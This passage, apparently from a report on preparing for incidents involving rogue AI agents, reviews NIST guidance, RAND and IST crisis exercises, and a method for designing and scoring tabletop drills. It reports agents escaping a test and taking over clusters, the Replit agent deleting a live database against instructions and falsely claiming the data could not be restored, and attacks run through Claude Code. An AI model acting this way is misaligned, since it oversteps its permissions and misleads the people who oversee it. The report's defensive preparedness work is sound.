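In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, according to CPO Magazine. Mitiga sells tools for detecting and containing attacks on cloud systems, including attacks that involve AI agents, so companies that feel exposed are likely customers, though the criticism could still be right.

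One of the agencies' ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and the reporting channels for outsiders are partly for victims' benefit. Telling the government and the public could also help victims who haven't noticed anything yet. But all the practices are voluntary, and each of these measures requires the company that runs the agent to act. A victim also can't use a reporting channel until it knows whose agent it is dealing with, and Hugging Face didn't know that for days.

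Like Hugging Face, a victim can also shut the agent out of only its own systems, and the agent may then move on to another victim. Parnes is therefore right that the guidance leaves a gap, although the agencies were open about writing mainly for companies that train and test agents. A victim needs its own plan. Even a very cooperative operator can't decide what the victim owes its customers, which is part of the vendor question from SANS.

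CISA's alert of November 2026 is closer to what a victim needs, although it concerns attackers who use agents on purpose. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA wants defenders to contain such intrusions faster, as government agencies and critical infrastructure face more AI-driven attacks. These attackers intend the harm, so investigators can sensibly ask what they want. In September 2025, for instance, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. Agents carried out 80–90% of that operation, which let the group attack many targets at once.

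In the first hour, a criminal's agent and an escaped test agent look much the same to the victim, as they did to Hugging Face. Later, a company that has lost control of a test can hand over its logs and shut the agent down, which a criminal won't do. A facilitator could use the same opening injects for both cases and reveal who was running the agent after the team has made its containment decisions.

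## Crisis exercises for governments and AI companies

Governments have also practised responding to an attack before learning who was behind it. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, ran four such exercises over two months from the spring of 2025. The players advised the US president on a cyberattack and learned only in the second half that AI agents had carried it out on their own. According to the after-action report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, and some of those responses were incompatible.

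### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting.

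Each of the two turns opens with a large inject. In the first, a briefer reports a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, when the government has confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate. The facilitator also asks the players to review their recommendations from the first turn.

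A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. These four groups had 50 players: seven current or former senior officials, ten other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one person from government and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, while all eleven players in the fourth came from government.

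A notetaker recorded each discussion. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes and picked out the questions that decisions depended on, and the capabilities and plans that players said or implied they wanted. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it leaves a lot to the analysts' judgement. Smith and colleagues also don't report how many players blamed each suspect, or what each group finally recommended.

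### Whom to blame, and what to do about China

Players said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States would struggle to get close technical cooperation from China while rushing forces towards Taiwan.

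Suppose the committee blames China and the president mobilises, but a week later they learn that rogue agents were responsible. Chinese officials, who knew they hadn't launched the attack, have spent that week watching the United States prepare for war. They might reasonably suspect that the Americans released the agents themselves to create a pretext. American officials would now have to ask them for help isolating infected data centres in China, and the agents would have had another week to spread.

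The opposite mistake, cooperating with China when it was the attacker, could be just as harmful. To lock down networks jointly, the United States would have to tell China which American systems were infected and how it had detected the infections. China would then learn which parts of its attack had worked. American forces would also be out of position if China then moved against Taiwan.

A coalition against terrorists seems safer because it doesn't threaten a nuclear power. Its main drawback is that police and intelligence agencies would spend weeks looking for suspects and their money while the AI agents kept spreading.

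One response to uncertainty about who attacked is to wait for better evidence, and players in all four groups suggested that the government invest in faster attribution. But they also worried about further attacks. Uncertainty about these is a reason to act now, and the players said it would push them towards more aggressive action.

Players partly got around this by looking for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Ferncliff's team would be doing much the same if it took away Harbor's edit access before knowing why the bookings had changed. Even "no-regret" responses can do harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital's records, for example,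 and the players asked for estimates of the side effects of emergency measures. But reconnecting a data centre that turns out to be clean would be much easier than undoing a mobilisation.

The list of suspects also mixes the question of who owned the agents with the question of whether anyone directed them. "China" names an owner, while "rogue agent" means that nobody directed the agents. Both could be true if the agents had escaped from a test at a Chinese company. The players saw this problem and asked for one capability to identify an agent's owner and another to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

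Nationality can also mislead investigators. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. An investigator could find links to both China and the United States even if neither government was involved.

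The agents could also be American. In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI needed about a week to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's test, roughly the gap between RAND's two turns. Both are private companies in friendly countries, and they could compare evidence. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state bank, officials in Beijing might have had the same discussion about the United States that players had in Robot Insurgency, and Washington would have had to persuade them that the break-in was an accident.

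### Doubts about stopping the agents

Many players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because it had spread so widely in the scenario. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and whom to call at the companies that made or ran them, including companies abroad. They would also need a way to switch off a machine that no longer responded to its own software, so some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. Two groups also discussed how the switches would affect security and civil rights.

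Players didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but that list is too broad for an engineer to use in deciding which pumping station to disconnect.

Most of their other requests were for things a government would have to arrange before a crisis. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a back channel to China for discussing rogue agents, and specialists who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Many players noted that most such specialists work at private companies, so the government might need a partnership with AI developers. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so any plan for working with companies and allies would depend on a separate, secure way to communicate.

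Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that people might smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. Both groups agreed that the government would need effective messages either way.

When players discussed attacking the agents, their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month later, Vermeer (2025), who co-wrote the report, examined the pulse option in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Nuclear explosions in space produce pulses that can damage electronics on the ground, but covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal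 siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack.

Vermeer finds the alternatives little better. A global internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete, because the internet has so many redundant routes. Specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue agent are still speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an agent that has spread around the world, which makes prevention especially important.

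This pessimism applies to an extreme case. Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and RAND's players faced agents that were already almost everywhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents still ran on models that OpenAI controlled, so its staff could turn them off once they decided to. Agents would be much harder for a government to stop if they had copied their own models onto machines that nobody could find.

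### How much four runs can show

Players in all four groups considered attribution critical, even though one group consisted entirely of people from government and another almost entirely of analysts. That agreement supports the result, but RAND had chosen a scenario that hid the attacker, so players could be expected to want to know who it was.

A later set of RAND exercises used a different scenario and raised different concerns. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, an invented AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own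 account of the model's risks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost most of its leverage over FlowGPT. Shamir and colleagues do not list attribution among the main issues, so it is probably central to crises in which the attacker is unknown, rather than to AI crises in general.

RAND also invited people partly for their knowledge of AI or their interest in it. The series was called "Day After AGI", so participants had good reason to suspect an AI agent from the start. A real committee might spend the first week arguing about whether China or terrorists were responsible, without considering a rogue agent. If so, the exercises understate the risk of a wrong attribution.

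The exercises can show which questions officials would ask, but not which response would have worked, because nobody can check the players' decisions against an outcome. RAND had prepared both turns in advance, so the agents spread in the second turn regardless of what the players had recommended in the first. A group that wanted to mobilise against China would have found its position awkward in hindsight, but the exercise had no Chinese government to react.

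RAND's claims are fairly modest. Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view, and Rich Girven, also of RAND, says the wider series aims for preparedness, not prediction. When Girven wrote, the series had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. Its donors include several that fund work on AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, but RAND says they have no influence over its findings. In one planned follow-up, RAND may give new groups the ability to attribute the attack quickly. This should be more informative than further runs of the same kind, because comparing the new groups with the first four could show whether quick attribution changes what players choose. The comparison won't be exact, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the response options between the original runs.

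### A possible loss of control at an AI company

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, held a crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, during a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. The scenario, described in the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), begins with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system. It then introduces signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and then the possibility that China has discovered AGI.

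RAND's players were responding to 26 deaths, so they knew something had happened, whereas the institute's players first had to decide whether the intelligence was true. Unconfirmed intelligence may be the more realistic way for a government to learn about a loss of control, because the company might not yet understand the incident or might deny it. Officials who intervene on a false report disrupt a company that has done nothing wrong, but if they wait for confirmation, they may miss the chance to act while the agents are still on the company's own machines.

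Some of the institute's players represented foreign governments, including China's, while others played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. This addresses a weakness of RAND's format, because a team playing China can refuse to help or make its own threat, and the American players then have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. The institute doesn't report what its China team did, how many people took part, or what anyone decided.

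Its stated lesson is that current ways of responding to crises "may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity" of threats driven by AI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The point about ambiguity is plausible and agrees with RAND's findings. The evidence about speed is weaker, because the institute gives no example of a decision that came too late, and almost any exercise that compresses a national crisis into one session will feel fast to the participants.

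### How AI companies prepare for the day after

In October 2026, Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

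The planning that Curi describes is mostly political and centres on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would meet serious obstacles. Much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure, for example, and anyone can already download open-weight models. This preparation makes sense for a company, but it does little to help an engineer decide whether to stop a test. Companies may rehearse that decision separately, and OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include such rehearsals.

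Very little is public about such exercises. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI companies whether they had carried out a full live emergency drill in the previous twelve months (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). The institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, said it had run at least one. Z.ai also said it had tested returning a model to an earlier version worldwide and could do so within twelve hours. That would be fast enough for a chatbot that had become too flattering but slow for a hijacked agent, since the agents at Hugging Face took over several clusters in about the same time.

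In the same survey, OpenAI described its formal response plans and on-call staff. As evidence that they worked, it cited a real event, the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists incident readiness exercises as a requirement of Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which Anthropic has since revised. No AI company seems to have published an after-action report from any of these exercises, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong in them or whether anyone fixed it.

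The political planning could also complicate attribution. Curi expects people to start assigning blame whether a company's own agents escaped from a test or an outsider misused a model already on sale. The second explanation would usually be easier for the company to defend. But the company would hold much of the evidence that could show which explanation was true, and a government might have to ask for it while executives were preparing what to tell Congress. A company could rehearse this by putting its engineers, lawyers and lobbyists in the same exercise. Halfway through, someone playing a government official would ask for the agents' logs, before the company had agreed on its public explanation.

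## Designing, running and scoring an exercise about an AI agent

A small organisation with no security team can hold a tabletop exercise about AI in an hour. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide, calls for three to five people, including a facilitator who doesn't need to be senior or an expert. They spend ten minutes on the scenario briefing, ten on a first discussion, thirty on injects and ten on agreeing what to do. Participants read the centre's general advice on AI beforehand but don't see the scenario until the day. They should finish with up to three priority problems and one to three actions the organisation could realistically take in the next few months.

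The guide's most useful advice is to follow up on vague answers. When someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. This works just as well in an exercise about an agent. If someone says they would switch the agent off, the facilitator can ask which switch, who has access to it and whether that person works on Sundays.

None of the guide's three scenarios involves an agent that acts on other systems. In one, a chatbot called Sam gives customers misleading information. In the others, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants, and a grant application drafted with AI contains false claims. These are all plausible problems, but none has to be stopped within minutes. The guide also tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works and back to accountability. That would be a mistake with an agent,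 because technical details, such as whether two agents share a key, can determine whether the team can stop it.

An organiser could still use the timetable. The middle half-hour has room for three to six injects of five to ten minutes each.

### Choosing a failure that could happen

Most companies are more likely to have an agent do something destructive with permissions that somebody gave it on purpose than to have a test escape like those at AI companies in 2026. Those escapes make dramatic scenarios, but most companies don't test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

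In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the agent at the time. By Lemkin's public account, the agent had instructions not to change anything without permission. It had valid access to the database, so no login check stopped it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

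The agent's false statement about recovery would make a good inject. If the team believed it, they might not try the backup, or might tell customers that their data was gone.

An agent can also do a lot of damage through a series of reasonable steps. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-technology company, who warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Venkata's example begins with an agent restarting an unhealthy service. A scenario writer could then have the restart disconnect every customer. They all log back in at once, the service looks even less healthy, and the agent restarts it again. An alarm for forbidden actions would not go off, because each restart is within the agent's permissions.

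Surveys suggest that incidents involving agents are common, but their estimates vary widely. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reported that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that the figure was 65% in another survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In June, Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reported a figure of 98% among 804 senior managers at companies that already ran agents and had annual revenue of at least $500 million.

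Chance doesn't explain much of this. In a random sample of 418 people, a result of 65% would have a margin of error of about five points. The wording probably matters more. Token Security's *65 percent of enterprises have already experienced AI agent security incidents* describes the 65% as covering incidents with "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", and some people would count a scheduled script as an autonomous workflow. Economist Enterprise counted "disruptive" incidents, which might include an agent being unavailable for an afternoon. Its announcement also doesn't limit them to the past year.

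All three surveys also had sponsors that sell related products. Zenity (47%) and Token Security (65%) sell security for AI agents, and Token Security helped write the questionnaire for its survey. Rubrik (98%) sells software for undoing agents' mistakes. A company shouldn't use any of these figures as its own probability of an incident.

The answers about preparation are more useful to a scenario writer because the questions leave less room for interpretation. In the 418-person survey, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, although 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block it automatically. Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents. Economist Enterprise found that 30% had robust, fully tested ways to undo what an agent had done.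 An exercise could plausibly begin with an agent that everyone thought had been retired months earlier, or with an approval request sent at 3 a.m. that nobody read.

### Starting from the loss

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applies a security version of a method for analysing accidents. The analyst first lists the losses the organisation must prevent, then the hazards (conditions that could lead to those losses), then the unsafe actions that could create each hazard, and only then the events that could cause those actions. Many exercises instead start with a cause, such as a stolen password, which tends to reveal to players what went wrong.

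An invented company rents out diggers and other building machinery. Its staff photograph each machine when a customer collects or returns it, and an AI agent tidies the photo storage.

- Loss: the company can't prove who damaged a machine.
- Hazard: the only copy of a photo can disappear while a customer might still dispute the bill.
- Unsafe action: the agent permanently deletes a photo that the company still needs.
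- Possible causes: a customer's hidden instruction, a software bug, or an agent that took "reduce the storage bill" too far.

Walsh and colleagues argue that attacks and accidents arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether someone meant harm, so one fix may prevent both. In this case, a thirty-day hold before permanent deletion would help with either cause. The method suits agents well because the team can work on the loss before it knows whether anyone intended it. Intent still affects what the team does next, because a thief, unlike a date bug, may come back by another route.

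Walsh and colleagues tested the method in a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding a military base, where an AI agent let one person supervise all the drones. A Blue team used the method to plan defences, and a Red team used a modified version to plan attacks without full knowledge of Blue's system. Both teams listed the same four losses, but Blue ranked loss of life first and Red ranked loss of sensitive information first.

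Red came up with 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 at least partly succeeded. In one successful attack, Red created ambiguous signals that the drones automatically went to investigate, as they were designed to, which drew them away from the real threat. Blue also missed one hazard on Red's list, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

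This was a single game that covered only attacks, so it didn't test the claim that accidents come from the same flaws. But it suggests that the people who design a system will miss a lot even with a careful method, so the engineers who built an agent shouldn't be the only people writing the scenario about it.

### Building the scenario

After choosing the rental company's loss, the organiser can map the agent. The map should fit on a page and show what the agent reads, what it can change, which credentials it holds, who owns it and who can stop it. Kovrr's *Agent incident response*, a software vendor's guide, also recommends noting for each tool whether anyone can reverse its actions.

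The organiser should check the map against the systems themselves, because the owner may remember the agent as it was at launch. If the owner lists two credentials and the storage system shows five, the organiser has found a problem before the exercise begins. Some organisers will have to start without documentation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which gives further results from the 418-person survey, reports that only 59% of organisations had clear documentation of what their agents were for.

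Next, the organiser writes injects that each fit more than one explanation. The rental company's exercise might open at 09:10 on Monday 16 November. A customer is disputing a £6,000 bill for a damaged digger, and the photos that would settle the matter have disappeared. The storage log shows that the agent deleted 4,300 photos on Saturday night. The facilitator then releases three more facts, several minutes apart:

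1. On Friday, the finance manager told the agent to cut the storage bill by a fifth.
2. A customer who uploaded a photo on Saturday added the note "please remove the earlier pictures".
3. The manager of the depot that rented out the digger opened its photo folder on Friday evening.

The finance manager's request may have led the agent to delete more than anyone wanted, or its timing may be a coincidence. The customer's note could be a prompt injection, but honest customers also write such notes after uploading a blurred picture. The depot manager may have been hiding a mistake or preparing for the dispute. A stolen key also remains possible, because so far the team has seen only the agent's name in a log.

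Participants learn the decisive fact late in the exercise. The agent was following a rule to delete photos more than 180 days old, and all the photos it wrongly deleted were from the first five days of a month. The company writes the day first in its dates, but the deletion tool expects the month first, so it read 03/11, meaning 3 November, as 11 March. It read dates from the sixth to the twelfth of a month as June or later, so it kept the recent photos from those days. It read dates from the thirteenth onward correctly because there is no thirteenth month.

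The facilitator should hold this fact back until the team has decided whether to stop the agent, what evidence to save and what to say to the customer. Otherwise the session tests whether people can fix a date bug. But if someone asks for a list of the deleted photos sorted by date, the facilitator should hand it over at once, even fifteen minutes early, because making a team wait after it asks a good question teaches it that investigating is pointless.

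An organiser who wants an uninstructed action instead can keep the same opening and change the ending. The late inject is then the agent's written plan, in which it calculates that deleting old photos alone won't cut the bill by a fifth and decides to delete newer ones too. The team's first decisions should be much the same with either ending, and it's worth asking the team afterwards whether the other ending would have changed them.

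The people who can stop the agent need to take part. At the rental company, that might be the contractor who looks after the storage system, and the contractor's deputy if there is one. If neither can attend, someone should phone them during the session to see whether they answer. *Tabletopping the tabletop* (Reid and Gourisetti, 2025), an account of an exercise that Google Cloud ran, also recommends inviting important vendors. The agent's model supplier may be the only party that can say which model version was running on Saturday night. Few suppliers will send someone to a small customer's exercise, so the company may have to settle for finding out which number to call.

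The invitation shouldn't mention AI. If it says "rogue agent exercise", nobody will spend long on the depot manager. "Missing photos exercise" would do.

### Intruder, insider or faulty product

Organisers usually borrow a script from a kind of incident their team already knows. At the rental company, three scripts would lead people to do quite different things on Monday morning.

If the script treats the agent as an outside intruder, the team replaces the keys, blocks unfamiliar addresses and looks for other systems the intruder reached. Security staff know these steps well, and the steps would be right if someone had stolen the storage key. But if the date bug is the cause, the agent would receive a new key and delete more photos the next Saturday, by which time the team may have reported the incident as resolved.

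An insider script fits the agent's position better, because the agent already has legitimate access and may misuse it. It leads the team to ask what access the agent needed, who supervised it and who approved its work. The comparison is less useful when the team tries to establish a motive. An employee may fear being caught, and colleagues may know about a grievance, such as a missed promotion. An agent's explanation of its conduct can be false without any such reason, and warning one agent has no effect on the next copy unless somebody changes its instructions.

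A team that treats the agent as a faulty product takes it out of service, records the exact version, contacts the supplier and works out which customers the fault affected. This would be the best script for the rental company. If the customer's note had been an attack, though, the team would have spent the morning on version numbers while the attacker tried other notes. Engineers may also declare the product sound after a single harmless rerun.

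It's better to have participants argue for competing explanations of the incident. Reid and Gourisetti recommend bringing together people with conflicting views. A facilitator could do this by asking the security lead to argue for ten minutes that somebody broke in, while the storage engineer argues that the software is faulty. Each has to name a piece of evidence that would change their mind, and the team gathers that evidence first.

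### Lessons from practitioners

Reid and Gourisetti's exercise took place at a biosecurity conference in 2025 and wasn't about AI agents. Twenty-five experts from fifteen organisations, split into five groups, played leaders of an invented drug manufacturer under attack. New facts showed that some of the players' early assumptions were wrong. Reid and Gourisetti recommend that players test hypotheses against evidence, and suggest asking an AI model what the team's analysis might be missing. The model may well suggest a cause that nobody in the room has considered. The facilitator should ask for the model's answer after players have written down their own, because otherwise the players may just adopt the model's list.

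Fried and Toledo (2026), consultants at Google's incident response business, Mandiant, write in *5 critical gaps in incident response planning* that security teams often hesitate to contain an incident because they fear taking an important system offline. They recommend that leaders approve in advance who makes the final decision to use the "kill switch". For an agent, the approval should also cover partial measures, such as removing its ability to delete files, because people will use these sooner than they will shut the agent down.

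Fried and Toledo also advise responders to have a tested way of communicating outside the company's normal systems, since an intruder may be reading its email. This matters even without an intruder, because many agents read staff chat or email as part of their job, and a message about how to shut down the agent could become part of its input. Half an hour into the exercise, a facilitator can ask whether the agent has access to the channel the team is using.

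Hengesbaugh advises large organisations to add an AI procedure to their existing incident plan, keeping the same leaders and methods of communication, rather than write a separate plan. A single plan would also help the rental company, which doesn't know on Monday morning whether it has an AI incident. With two plans, it would have to guess the cause before choosing which one to open.

### Scoring the team

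A common way to score an exercise is to compare players' actions with the plan they were meant to follow. Mandiant's *Tabletop Exercise*, a datasheet for its paid service, describes consultants who compare players' decisions with both the client's plans and what Mandiant considers good practice. If the plan is bad, scoring against it alone would reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a team could follow the plan perfectly by disabling the agent's account while a sub-agent kept deleting photos.

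For a scenario in which an agent with valid credentials carries out a bulk operation that nobody authorised, Kovrr suggests asking which control stopped it, which record shows what it did, who classified the incident and how quickly, and what the team could reverse. An unclear answer counts as a finding. These are good questions, but people in a meeting can answer all of them confidently and be wrong.

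The table shows an invented example. The rental company's team first discusses the missing photos in a tabletop exercise. Two weeks later, it runs a drill with a practice agent that has the same kinds of credentials as the real one and deletes a dummy file every ten seconds. The stopping time is the time of the last deletion, so it doesn't depend on a participant's memory.

| Measure | Target | Answer in the discussion | Result in the drill |
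|---|---|---|---|
| Time to name the agent's owner | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Credentials found | 5 of 5 | "They're all on the list" | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Time to stop the agent | 10 minutes | "About five minutes" | 34 minutes |
| Evidence kept | 8 of 8 items | "The logs have everything" | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The team appears to meet all four targets in the discussion but misses every one in the drill. The owner it named has moved to another department, and finding out who took over takes another twelve minutes. The credential list was accurate in March, but somebody has since added two keys.

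Of the 34 minutes, the team spent six finding someone with administrator rights, eleven getting approval and two revoking the storage key. The practice agent kept deleting for the remaining fifteen because revoking the key didn't end its open session. The person who said "about five minutes" in the discussion was thinking of the revocation and had allowed some extra time for it. If the real agent deleted 40 photos a minute, the company would lose 1,360 photos in 34 minutes, compared with 200 in five.

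The breakdown also shows which delays to fix first. Approving use of the kill switch in advance would save up to eleven minutes, and shorter sessions could save most of another fifteen. Training people to revoke keys faster would save almost nothing.

Five of the eight pieces of evidence are ones that Hengesbaugh says a team may lose quickly: prompts, outputs, session context, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls. The organiser adds the agent's standing instructions, the model version and the storage system's own log. The team lost the memory and the session context when someone restarted the agent. It couldn't get the storage log because the connection that copied it to the central system had failed in August. Fried and Toledo describe a similar case from real investigations, in which responders needed a company's remote-access logs and found that the feed had broken months earlier.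 Nobody would discover a broken feed in a discussion unless someone opened the log.

Combining the four measures into one score would be a mistake. An average would make a team that stops the agent quickly but destroys its memory look like one that preserves everything while the agent keeps deleting files. The company should decide beforehand which measure matters most for the loss it chose. If nobody can recover the deleted photos, stopping time matters most. If the storage system kept deleted files for thirty days, the team could work more slowly and save the evidence.

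The four measures also don't show whether the team reasoned well about the cause. To check this, a facilitator can ask everyone at twenty and forty minutes to write down privately how likely they think each explanation is. If most players are 90% sure at twenty minutes that the depot manager did it, they have decided too early, because the evidence so far fits several other causes. It is a more serious problem if they are still that sure after seeing the pattern in the dates.

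The scores should describe the organisation's arrangements, not individuals, in keeping with the National AI Centre's advice to run a no-blame session. The delay at the rental company arose because the owner had changed jobs and the plan required an approval that took eleven minutes, not because anyone was slow. If the after-action report names the person who restarted the agent, staff will be more careful about what they admit next time.

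In a drill, the practice agent should work on dummy files with credentials that can't reach real files, and the organiser should have a separate way to stop it. The company can repeat the drill with a different hidden credential each time, so that the team has to search instead of remembering the answer. Fried and Toledo recommend practising evidence collection at least every six months, because operating system updates can stop forensic tools from working. The same interval seems reasonable for agent drills, with an extra drill whenever an agent gains a powerful new tool.

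Not every company can afford this, and a discussion is still much better than nothing. A company that only holds a discussion can choose one of the answers given and test it on the spot. The SANS question about a randomly chosen service account would suit this. The rental company could look for the answer during the ten minutes the Australian timetable allows for wrapping up, and would learn whether ten minutes is enough.

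### Whether exercises improve later performance

No published study seems to have tested whether a tabletop exercise helps a team handle a later incident involving an AI agent. Much of the support for exercises comes from people who organise or sell them. Reid and Gourisetti answer "a resounding yes" to whether such exercises can save lives, but they report no measurements of how participants performed afterwards. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary for CyberScoop, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because plans and checklists alone won't expose their blind spots. They are probably right, but it is easier to support the claim that exercises find weaknesses than the claim that they improve people's performance.

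If a drill shows that revoking a key leaves a session open for fifteen minutes, the company can shorten the session and only has to measure it again to know whether this helped. It is much harder to show that the exercise will help participants think more clearly in a real incident, or keep several explanations in mind for longer. People usually do better on a second, similar exercise, but this is partly because they have learned what facilitators tend to hide.

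A large company with many similar teams could test this. It could give half of them, chosen at random, a tabletop exercise about an agent, then surprise all of them three months later with the same unfamiliar drill. Assessors who don't know which teams had practised should compare how long each team took to stop the agent and how much evidence the team kept. With only eight or ten teams, the result would be weak unless the difference were very large, because one absent administrator could add half an hour to a team's time.

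Real incidents are a poor substitute for such a test. Companies that hold exercises probably also keep better logs and employ more security staff, so they might respond faster even if the exercises did nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance found in the Zenity survey that organisations took hours or days to detect and respond to agent incidents. Those times could be much shorter, but the finding gives little basis for estimating how much an exercise would reduce them.
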